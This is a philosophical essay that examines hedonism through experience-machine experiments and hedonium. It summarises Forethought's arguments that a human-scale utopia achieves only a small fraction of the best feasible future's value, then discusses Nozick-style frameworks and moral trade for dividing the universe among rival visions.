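Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known challenge to the idea that only experience matters. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all real. Nozick asked readers to ignore practical worries, such as who would run the machines or look after the people outside. He thought most people would still refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that humans did not make.

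For decades philosophers treated this as a decisive refutation of hedonism about well-being, but experiments have since made it look much less so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports most of the results below, and *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) gives more detail on two of them.

| Choice | Share choosing pleasure |
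|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Enter the machine, in a shorter description | 29% |
| Take a pill that gives the pleasure without a false world | 53% |
| Stay in a machine one is already in, when real life would be worse | 87% |
| Machine for a stranger who has already spent half his life in one | 55% |

Felipe De Brigard asked 24 students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along, and only 3 chose to leave. He concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. His sample was tiny, but Basil Smith found something similar in a more varied group from two countries, where 71% stayed in the machine when leaving meant starting a new life in reality.

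Smith does not think the people who chose to stay in the machine were being irrational. According to *Experience machine experiments*, he suggests that people may want to keep their existing relationships, which they would lose by leaving. If so, De Brigard's result reflects an attachment to particular people as well as a dislike of change, and it does not support hedonism.

Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent equal time in Nozick's experience machine and in reality. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. Weijers traced 16 points to the removal of irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the stranger's divided past. Status quo bias therefore explains part of the usual refusal, but probably less than half. About a third of those who refused Nozick's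 offer gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down.

The experiments show that "nearly everyone would refuse" is a poor argument against hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true. 45% of participants chose reality for the stranger, which nobody should have done if pleasure were all that mattered. Weijers thinks his fairest version gives no strong evidence either way.

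Crisp's 2003 draft, also called *Hedonism Reconsidered*, avoids the choice by comparing two complete lives. One woman writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and is kind and brave. The other has exactly the same experiences but spends her whole life in a machine. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them. Crisp accepts that most people will recoil from this, but he offers the hedonist several replies.

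- People who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it. Caring about achievement for its own sake may be a useful habit, and our reaction to the machine may come from that habit.
- Early humans who achieved more probably won food and esteem, so people may have learned to prize achievement whether or not it is good in itself. Crisp admits that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but he thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions.
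- A third woman has all the first one's achievements and enjoys none of them. It is hard to see what good her life does her.

The last reply is the best of these, but achievement might be worthless without enjoyment and still make an enjoyable life better, just as salt improves a meal but isn't worth eating alone. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view.

Even people who would enter Nozick's machine may not want hedonium. In the machine they would still seem to have friends, memories and a novel to finish, but hedonium includes none of these. Inglis (2021) tested something much closer to hedonium, asking people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want. Some may have imagined being bored, which the machine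 would prevent, or reacted to the thought of heroin. Still, 5.3% is far below the 55% who chose a pleasant virtual life for a stranger.

### Haydn and the oyster

In Crisp's thought experiment, an angel offers a waiting soul a choice between the life of Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will compose wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The oyster's only experience is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contained a million times as much pleasure per year, the oyster's total pleasure would exceed his after 77 million years.

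Plato used an oyster to argue against hedonism long before Crisp did. In the *Philebus*, Socrates describes a life of perfect pleasure with an oyster's mind and points out that the creature could not appreciate any of it. Modern hedonists reply that pleasure has to be conscious to count. That reply does not answer Crisp's version, because his oyster feels its pleasure.

Crisp suggests that a hedonist can instead appeal to the quality of what people enjoy. A woman who loves both iced lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* might say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel, because lemonade has no wit and no characters. She can say this and still believe that only enjoyment matters to her well-being. If some pleasures are better than any amount of simpler ones, the designer of hedonium would have to build minds that could enjoy Austen or something greater, and those minds would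 need language, memory and some understanding of other people.

But Crisp then has the angel offer to alter the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp thinks the hedonist must accept that the oyster's life would then be better. Anyone designing hedonium is in the angel's position, since they decide what the new minds want and how strongly. On this account, Crisp's appeal to quality can explain why Haydn's life is better for people as they are now, but it gives a designer no reason to make minds like theirs.

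### Pleasure without anyone living a life

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that a civilisation maximising pleasure would probably not produce the happy lives that utilitarians often describe when they write about the long-term future. Today, the only way to create more pleasure is to improve the lives of humans and other animals, or to create more such lives. Once designers can make other things that feel pleasure, happy lives will be one of many ways to produce it, and probably not the most efficient.

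The essay gives the example of a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend. A computer could simulate his state of mind, let him hear her say yes, and run that moment on a loop. This would presumably take much less computing power than simulating the years in which they met, argued and fell in love.

Letting simulated people meet might also take too much computation. The essay compares them with players in an online game, where the server has to send each player's actions to everyone nearby. A hundred players who are far apart need a hundred connections to the server. If they all meet in one place, the server must also keep track of 4,950 pairs of players. A designer might therefore get more pleasure from a given computer by simulating many separate Robinson Crusoes, each alone with some trees and rocks, even if each were a little less happy than he would be among friends. An excitable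 butterfly drinking nectar from a marigold might produce the most pleasure for the computation used, in which case the ideal universe would repeat that one experience everywhere.

A hedonist could reply that this will never happen, because perhaps only a being with beliefs, plans and a sense of its own past can feel pleasure. The essay answers by comparing pleasure to national income. Someone who cares about income only as long as it makes people better off does not ultimately care about income. Likewise, someone who would reject the butterflies if they were possible already values something besides pleasure, even if science shows that such butterflies are impossible.

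Another reply is to count pleasure only when it is part of a life. This avoids the butterflies but gives up the simplicity that made hedonism attractive. If pleasure is valuable only as part of a life, perhaps something else about lives is valuable too. The rule might also exclude the pleasures of some animals, depending on what counts as a life. Desire theorists have a similar problem, since minds with easily satisfied wishes could be just as brief.

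The remaining option is to accept the butterflies. This is consistent, and some hedonists say that experiences matter rather than the people who have them. But hedonists who take this option can't recommend their future by describing happy people in it.

### Repeating the same experience

The looped proposal also raises the question of whether a second run is worth as much as the first. The man remembers nothing of the earlier runs, so he can't get bored. Karnofsky mentions a similar world, in which a single nice moment repeats forever, as one form of his most radical utopia.

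It is unclear how many experiences a repeated program produces. Two identical computers running the same mind might produce two experiences, or only one that happens in two places. Bostrom's methods for saving resources make counting harder, because minds that share most of their machinery may not be fully separate. If identical programs produce only one experience, a galaxy full of identical hedonium would contain no more pleasure than a single machine.

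Suppose instead that each run is a separate experience. A strict hedonist will say each is worth the same, because each feels equally good. People who value variety may think each repeat adds less value than the last. If the second run counted for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on, a million runs would be worth only about 14 times as much as one, while a million different moments of equal pleasure would be worth a million times as much. On this view, a designer should make many kinds of happy mind. Forethought warns that if diversity matters, a future of nearly identical lives could lose almost all its value.

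Discounting repeated experiences is much less attractive when they are painful. If a million identical minds were in agony, few people would say that this was only 14 times as bad as one, or that rescuing the millionth hardly mattered. Someone could discount repeated pleasures but not repeated pains, though they would need to explain why repetition matters for one and not the other. They would also need to say how different two experiences must be before both count in full. Otherwise a designer could avoid the discount through trivial variations, such as giving each butterfly a marigold with a slightly different number of petals.

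## How much value a human-scale utopia leaves out

A hedonist may see a free and abundant human future as a waste of resources that could have supported far more pleasure. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion without assuming hedonism. They accept that common-sense utopia would be wonderful, but argue that on most plausible moral views it would have only a small part of the value humanity could achieve.

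### Measuring value with gambles

"A small part" means little without a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill take theirs from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Placing another future between these two requires comparing two options.

1. That future happens for certain.
2. The best feasible future happens with probability p, and otherwise humanity goes extinct.

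A future's value is the probability p at which someone judges that future to be as good as a p chance of the best one. For example, a future as good as a 70% chance of the best one is worth 0.7.

Readers can try this on the earlier choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10% chance of the best future. Those who prefer the certain utopia value it at more than 0.1. They can raise the 10% until the gamble looks equally good. If they have to raise it to 50%, they think common-sense utopia is "mostly great" in Forethought's terms, and if they have to raise it to 90%, they think it is near-best.

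The test is about which option is better, and Forethought treats that as a separate question from which one it would be right to choose. Someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to risk other people's lives on it. "Extinction" here means that humanity disappears and no morally valuable successor replaces it, so a future of happy artificial minds would not count as extinction. The "best feasible future" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, or roughly the best of 10,000 futures drawn at random according to how likely each is.

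A moral view is easygoing if many different futures come close to the best one, and fussy if very few do. As a rough threshold, Forethought calls a view fussy if it implies that fewer than 1% of futures would be mostly great, assuming that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome for its own sake. The last condition matters because people can hit a narrow target by aiming at it. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) compares this with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but engineers build them all the time.

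### One mistake may be enough

Abundance and freedom fix the problems that people notice and want to solve, but Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about the problems that people don't notice or don't want to solve. For most of history, people lived in societies with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. A future society could likewise be rich, free and contented while missing most of the value it could have had. For example, it might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

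Its people might also care too little about later generations. In an example adapted from Forethought, people in 2100 value each year 2% less than the year before. They can make the next year one unit better by making every year from 2300 onwards half a unit worse, for a million years. With the discount, the later losses add up to only 0.44 units, so they accept, even though the undiscounted losses come to nearly 500,000 units.

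Forethought also tries to explain why a near-best future seems so close. People often think that fixing one problem would make their lives almost perfect, but after fixing it they notice others. They may make the same mistake about societies. This gives some reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is about as good as things could get, though it doesn't show how much better things could get.

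Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a single flaw could do so much damage. The model treats a future's value as the product of several factors, an idea introduced with the happiness machines, and each factor lies between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03.

If a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 2⁻ᴺ, even though the average factor is 0.5. With five factors, that is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is also worth only about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

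In this example, Forethought uses the 99.9th percentile (0.48) as the best feasible future, although its formal definition uses the 99.99th (about 0.64). About 1.5% of futures reach half of 0.48, while only 0.6% reach half of 0.64. The model therefore counts as fussy under the formal definition but just misses the 1% threshold under the looser one.

The assumption of independence matters much more. A society that thinks carefully about the welfare of digital minds will probably also think carefully about population ethics, so a future that scores well on one factor may score well on others. In the extreme case, all the factors in a given future have the same score, and the average future is worth 1/(N + 1).

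| Number of factors | Average value if they are independent | Average value if they always match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.01 |

About 13% of futures are mostly great when the five factors match, compared with 0.6% when they are independent. Moorhouse points out that linking the factors can greatly improve the average future without improving the average score of any factor. But some factors may conflict. For instance, a society that gives people more autonomy may also let them cause more suffering.

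The decision to multiply matters most. If a future's value is instead the average of the same five independent factors, about 62% of futures are mostly great. The model shows what follows if value is a product, but gives little reason to believe that it is one. The earlier examples of severe depression and the contented baby suggest that the truth lies somewhere between adding and multiplying.

Carl Shulman, who coined the word "hedonium", raised a different problem in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. If a great many factors all have to go right, people who fix one will still get many others wrong. They might raise the value of the future from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, which is ten times better but still almost nothing. Shulman concluded that much more is at stake if a wiser and richer society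 would tend to get everything right unless a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, stopped it.

MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors but not necessarily with five. People might also be in a world where every factor but one was already right, or find a way to improve all of them together. His reply defends the model as a guide to action only if there are few factors. But Forethought lists more than a dozen issues on which a society could go badly wrong, and expects there are others nobody has thought of.

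*The case for trying to make good futures better* (2026), by a writer at Forethought, reaches the same conclusion from history. It argues that no past society came close to achieving as much value as it could, so we shouldn't expect a future one to without some special force pushing it that way. The essay puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. In its simple model, the other nine in ten surviving futures are each worth 1% as much. The average surviving future is then worth 10.9% as much as a near-best one, and more than nine-tenths of that value comes from the near-best case. History is some evidence that societies have blind spots, though no past society had the wealth, knowledge or freedom of common-sense utopia.

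### When more stars always mean more value

Forethought's other argument, which doesn't depend on the toy model, starts from how the best achievable value changes as a civilisation gains resources. On the total view, a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. Forethought calls such views linear because achievable value rises in proportion to resources.

Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which Forethought takes to occupy only our solar system, would achieve far less, since the 20 billion galaxies contain about 10²² stars.

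These fractions assume that settling other galaxies is a realistic possibility. If the chance of that were below one in 10,000, the 99.99th percentile future might not extend beyond the Milky Way, and an ideal society there would count as near-best even on a linear view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if humanity survives, it will probably spread widely across other star systems.

Most of the loss comes from common-sense utopia being so small, and much less from its inhabitants being human. To see this, suppose that each of the 10²² stars could support one such utopia. The table also uses two made-up figures from earlier sections, in which digital minds got 30 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and happiness machines felt 10,000 times as much pleasure.

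| Future | If human lives are the best use of resources | If another use is 30 times better | If another use is 10,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human utopia around one star | 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Human utopia around every star | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Someone who holds a linear view but thinks human lives are the best use of resources has a very strong reason to want more people, but no reason to want anything non-human. Even if happiness machines were 10,000 times better per unit of resources, a universe of human villages would be worth vastly more than a single solar system of them.

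A human-scale universe would still be far from the best if some other use of resources were much better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think one probably is. They expect value per unit of resources to have a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with personal wealth or city size. On a linear view, each part of the universe counts separately, so the best future should copy the best arrangement of matter as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If a civilisation divided its resources equally among ten uses, one of which was a hundred times as good as each of the others, it would achieve only about 11% of the possible value.

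Some of the evidence for this comes from extreme human experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky made a similar claim about the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Forethought suspects both men exaggerated. It also cites a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, memories of intensity are a poor measure of value, and evidence from human brains doesn't directly show what other kinds of minds could experience.

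Uncertainty makes the argument stronger. If there is even a 10% chance that some kind of mind is 1,000 times as good a use of resources as a human life, it is at least 100 times as good in expectation, so the argument doesn't require confidence that such minds are possible. But relying on expected value this way becomes harder to accept as the chances get smaller.

### A one in 100,000 chance

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice that makes linear views look absurd. The choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

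On a linear view, the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵, while an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would be worth only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The gamble would therefore be about 200,000 times better than a perfect galaxy, and better by an even larger factor than a perfect solar system, although it would almost certainly leave nobody alive. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of enormous value above a guaranteed excellent outcome.

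Someone with a linear view can refuse the gamble by adding a moral rule against taking such risks, which makes the view safer to act on. But Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that something still seems wrong with ranking the gamble so highly.

A defender of linear views could reply that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. Surveys have found that the amount people will pay for charitable projects often depends little on how much good the projects would do. But people may also have poor intuitions about the best feasible future, which nobody has seen, and on a linear view that future must be almost unimaginably good. Anyone who would refuse the gamble no matter how good the prize was has a reason to think that value has an upper limit.

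### When value has a limit

If value has an upper limit, common-sense utopia might already come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views with such a limit bounded, and argue that most of them are fussy too. Whether a bounded view is fussy depends on what the limit applies to and how the view combines good things with bad ones.

The limit on value might apply to the whole universe. Suppose the universe is worth n/(n + 1), where n is the number of good star systems anywhere. If humanity is alone, its first good system takes the universe halfway to the limit. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and other civilisations may already have filled much of it. If they have 10³⁰ good systems, each of humanity's 10²² would add almost the same minute amount, so humanity should in practice treat value as linear in the number of good systems it creates.

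This works for many curves but not all. If the universe were worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, each new system would add half as much as the one before, however many the aliens had, so humanity's first good system would always provide half of everything humanity could add. But if bad systems cancelled good ones, and humanity created a hundred bad ones, the loss would be more than 10³⁰ times as large as the gain from the first good one, so even a tiny chance of a bad future could outweigh any chance of a good one.

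The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. To illustrate this with the same curve, let n good systems be worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and n bad systems be worth the negative of that. Common-sense utopia around a single star is then worth 0.5, just enough to be mostly great. Someone who counts goods and bads separately applies the curve to each and adds the results. Someone who nets them first subtracts the number of bad systems from the number of good ones, then applies the curve.

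| What humanity does with the 10²² stars | Goods and bads counted separately | Goods and bads netted first |
|---|---|---|
| One good system, the rest empty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All good | 1 | 1 |
| One bad, the rest good | 0.5 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Ten bad, the rest good | 0.001 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | 0 |
| Half good, half bad, except for one bad system left empty | 0 | 0.5 |

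#### Counting separately

On a view that counts goods and bads separately, one bad system among 10²² halves the value of the universe, and ten make it hardly better than extinction. The same proportion of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be about four-millionths of a cent. Almost any large civilisation would have at least that proportion of bad things, so Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view fussy. If bad things matter more than good ones, or if their badness has no limit, even less would be enough to spoil a future.

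This kind of fussiness does not support vast non-human futures. If 1% of what happens in every system is bad, then on the same curve a civilisation of seven systems is worth 0.94, one of a hundred is worth 0.5, and one of a thousand is worth 0.001. A small human-scale utopia could therefore be near-best, while a much larger one, just as happy on average, would be almost worthless. Many people will find that hard to believe, since the larger civilisation has the same proportion of good to bad.

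#### Netting first

The table's last column shows the easygoing view that Forethought was looking for, on which a large civilisation can have many flaws and still be close to the best. The last two rows show the view's main weakness, which Forethought calls scale-tipping. A universe half full of horrors is worth no more than extinction, but removing one bad system out of 5 × 10²¹ makes it mostly great.

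Counting only the difference humanity makes has another drawback. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of value, and humanity has two options.

| | If the rest of the universe has 0 | If the rest of the universe has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Humanity adds 1, for a total of 1 | Humanity adds 1, for a total of 11 |
| Option B | Humanity adds 11, for a total of 11 | Humanity removes 8, for a total of 2 |

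Option A gives the universe an even chance of 1 or 11, and option B gives it an even chance of 2 or 11, so B is clearly better for the universe. But on the curve used above, humanity's contribution is worth 0.5 under A, which adds 1 for certain, and almost nothing under B, which has an even chance of adding 11 or removing 8. Someone who cares only about humanity's contribution would therefore choose A. In the essay's terms, such views violate stochastic dominance.

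Easygoing views of this kind may also favour extinction. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one. Limiting how bad a future can be creates another problem, because someone in a world that was already terrible could then accept a gamble that might add any amount of further suffering.

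In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader called OscarD suggested avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average well-being by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others would then change very little. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest theory of this type, and agreed that it avoids the problem. But he said it would still have to count only humanity's contribution, or it would become linear in practice, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favoured the total view.

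Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude, mostly by elimination, that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. But every view they consider has at least one result that most people would reject. Scale-tipping and preferring a 0.001% chance of survival to a happy galaxy are both strange. Their argument makes it hard to be confident that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything possible, but it does not make the linear estimate of 10⁻²² much easier to believe.

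### Comparisons that some people refuse

All these numbers depend on the assumption that any two futures are comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equally good. Forethought calls this a very substantive assumption. Someone might compare a galaxy of human villages with a galaxy of blissful artificial minds and find neither better. If she thought they were exactly equal, she would
 prefer the villages once they were made slightly happier. If she still found neither better, she doesn't think they are equal, and there may be no single p at which a gamble is exactly as good as the villages. In that case, she could not say what fraction of the best future's value a human-scale utopia would achieve.

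Other people reject the idea that futures are good or bad from an impartial point of view. Bernard Williams thought that every judgement of value comes from a human outlook, so he might not have accepted a scale on which humanity's disappearance could be an improvement. MacAskill suspects that even people who reject impartial goodness need something like it to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. This is plausible for such an extreme case, but people can agree that the first future is worse without having a view on whether a human village is worth a thirtieth or a ten-thousandth as much as some other use of its resources.

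The toy model and the scale from 0 to 1 also leave out futures that are worse than extinction. In April 2026, Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse. One reader argued that people in the far future would be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely or unimportant. Including them would make the average future worse. It could also make common-sense utopia more attractive, since giving it up in the hope of something better would risk ending up with something terrible.

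### A small fraction of an enormous good

Common-sense utopia would be far better than the present world, even if it scored only 0.00001 on Forethought's scale. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said it would be a mistake to see such a future as barren, and acknowledged that the way he and MacAskill had presented their numbers could encourage that impression. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be "entirely real" whatever else was possible. The score doesn't measure how good life there would be. On a linear view, it would fall by half if astronomers found that humanity could reach twice as many galaxies, although nobody's life would have got any worse.

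The present world would do no better on the same scale. MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future. Almost everyone considers the first gap large and worth closing, and learning about the second gives them no reason to change their minds. They have reason to be disappointed with common-sense utopia only if choosing it would prevent something much better.

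Moorhouse also described a way to remain easygoing without a theory of the whole universe. A person might consider the future great as long as her own part of it is as she wants it and everywhere else avoids what she finds morally repugnant. She might expect nearly all of the universe to follow values she doesn't share and still be satisfied, perhaps because she could trade with the people or minds who hold them. Moorhouse thinks views like this are less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

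## Dividing the future among different visions

Moorhouse gives the example of someone who would be satisfied as long as her own part of the universe was as she wanted it. This suggests that people may not have to choose between human and non-human futures. Several kinds of utopia could exist at once, each with inhabitants who prefer it.

### Communities with a way out

Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal of this kind in 1974, in the same book as his experience machine. He listed more than thirty people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asked readers to describe one society that would be best for all of them. He thought nobody could, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community on any plan and nobody has to join or stay. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and protect each person's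 right to leave.

The communities in Nozick's framework could be much stricter than the framework itself. One might restrict its members' reading or sexual behaviour, and a small commune could require everyone to share everything equally. Nozick thought such rules acceptable because members would have agreed to them, although a state could not rightly impose them on everyone.

He also argued that the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everybody. He thought people were too complicated for anyone to design that society in advance, and compared the attempt to cavemen planning the best society for all time. Under the framework, people would try out many communities, abandon those they disliked and copy those that worked. Karnofsky's step-by-step improvement also relies on trial and error, but in this framework many groups would run their trials at the same time.

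Karnofsky's world of doors lets people choose between whole worlds. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. These lead to the worlds on Karnofsky's spectrum, which runs from today's world without its plainly bad parts to a world of constant pleasure. Anyone can design another world and add a door that leads to it.

Citizens also choose a rule for reconsidering. They might remember the waiting room and return whenever they silently recite a pass code. Or they might forget that they can leave, and return to the waiting room after ten years, free to resume their old life or try another door. Those who remember cannot reliably convince those who have forgotten. People live long enough for about two attempts of 60 or 70 years behind each door.

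Forgetting that there is an easy way out can help people who want their struggles to feel real. Yudkowsky worried that an easy way round a challenge spoils it even for those who never use it, but it cannot distract someone who does not know about it.

### People who cannot choose to leave

Children have not agreed to join the communities they are born into. Nozick accepted that they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but saw that a strict community might not want them to hear about a much freer one a hundred miles away. He left the problem unsolved. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that badly educated children might be unable to function anywhere else, and mentions legislation as one remedy. Legislation would help, but someone would have to decide what every child must learn. A community that farmed by hand might not survive if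 it taught its children enough to make leaving a realistic choice.

The problem is worse if communities contain different kinds of mind. A girl from a human village could perhaps become posthuman at eighteen, but a child whose parents gave her a posthuman mind before birth might have no way to find out what an ordinary human life is like.

Karnofsky has every citizen start in the waiting room. But people behind some of the doors raise families, and he does not explain what happens to their children. The children could visit the waiting room when they grew up. A young woman who then chose another door might lose touch with her parents, and if they had chosen to forget the waiting room, they would not understand where she had gone.

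Nozick considered a problem similar to that of altered minds in a thought experiment behind his framework. Each person imagines a world, which then comes into existence, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A tyrant could get around this freedom to leave by imagining people who want nothing more than to be his slaves. Nozick therefore ruled out imagining people in ways one knows will make them want to stay.

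Nobody could design people in 1974, so he needed this rule only for the thought experiment. A civilisation that could design minds would need a similar law, which would be hard to write. Strictly applied, the rule would forbid hedonium, whose designers make minds that want nothing else or cannot want anything. It might also forbid parents from choosing ordinary human nature for their children to help them enjoy village life.

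Adults who alter themselves raise a different difficulty. Someone behind the door to constant pleasure would probably never recite her pass code, even though she would be free to. The ten-year rule protects her better, because it brings her back without her having to ask. But it works only if she regains her earlier judgement in the waiting room, and even then she might crave the pleasure as an addict does. Nothing in Karnofsky's description stops her from choosing a rule that never brings her back. Nozick would probably have let her, since he believed a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

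A right to leave also gives limited protection against abuse. Nozick admitted that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply to someone who has put down roots and made friends than to someone deciding whether to join. He suggested that people could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community changes. This would help careful adults who have bargaining power, but not people whose community keeps them ignorant of the alternatives. A digital community could pause anyone who tried to leave. Someone who had forgotten the waiting room might spend ten years with a cruel husband before learning that she could have left.

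To prevent such abuse, an outside authority would need the power to enter any community, speak to its members in private and remove anyone who wanted to leave. That seems a reasonable condition for letting very different societies exist, but it means that none of them could be fully independent.

### One galaxy and all the others

Separate communities still have to divide resources. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Moral Trade* (2015) that people with different moral views can make exchanges that leave each side thinking its own view is better satisfied. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Bob, who cares about litter, agrees to start recycling if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops littering.

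Forethought considers how the whole reachable universe could be divided between different visions. If most people would be almost completely satisfied with common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have all the other reachable galaxies.

According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the expansion of space puts 95% of the galaxies we can now observe permanently beyond our influence, leaving about 20 billion within reach. The second group would therefore give up one part in 20 billion of what it wanted. The same fraction of the world's wealth would be about $20,000.

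The table shows how well each group does by its own standards, where 1 is the best possible result. It assumes that the first group needs only one galaxy and doesn't care about the rest, that the second group values every galaxy equally, and that neither sees any value in the other's utopia.

| Arrangement | Group content with human-scale lives | Group that values scale |
|---|---|---|
| They fight with even odds and the winner takes everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
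| Each takes 10 billion galaxies | 1 | 0.5 |
| The first takes one galaxy and the second takes the rest | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, likewise argues that rivals may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

The last arrangement could work even if the second group was small. If it had 1% of the resources and didn't trade, it would achieve only 1% of what it wanted. But it could trade its share of the Milky Way, or resources available sooner, for distant galaxies that the majority had no use for. Forethought expects most of this bargaining to happen before anyone has settled much of space, so the groups would be trading claims to places nobody had reached.

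*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, shows that both groups can gain from a trade even if the first group places some value on distant galaxies. Suppose all the nearby resources are worth 100 points to the first group and all the distant ones are worth 1, while the second group's values are the reverse. Splitting both kinds equally gives each group 50.5 points, while letting each group take the kind it prefers gives each 100. Two standard theories of bargaining recommend this exchange, one because it maximizes the product of the two gains and the other because it gives both sides the same proportional gain.

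The essay describes the result as layered like an onion, with Earth at the center. Earth keeps ordinary human life without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, change their bodies or move into virtual worlds. The outermost layers contain non-human minds and hedonium, which is matter arranged for the greatest welfare. The essay favors dividing space over dividing time, because if human-scale life had the first million years and hedonium had the rest, someone would eventually have to tell the last families that their time was over.

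The writer puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, by multiplying four rough estimates.

| Condition | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Both kinds of values have similar influence when people divide the resources | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% |

These numbers are guesses, and the writer says they could easily change. A reader criticized the essay for starting with an attractive future and then looking for reasons to expect it, and the writer accepted this as fair. The list is still useful because it shows that a bargain can be unlikely even if it would be good for everyone.

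### When there is no good bargain

The galaxy example works because one group is easy to satisfy. Suppose instead that one group wants as much hedonium as possible and another wants as many wise minds as possible. Both hold linear views, so every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other. An equal split between them gives each half of what it wanted, and an equal split among ten such groups would give each a tenth.

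Groups with different visions might do better by looking for what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", such as a society of minds that are both blissful and wise. If this gave each group 80% of the value it would get from using all the resources for its own vision, both would prefer it to splitting the resources. But if the most efficient pleasure belonged to something like a butterfly on a marigold, adding wisdom might use up nearly all the resources. Forethought thinks that two linear views would rarely gain much from a compromise, because each is likely to have a very specific best use of resources.

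Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have more in common with each other than with an environmentalist, but either could strike a better bargain with the environmentalist than with the other. A human-scale utopia could face the same problem over small places. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

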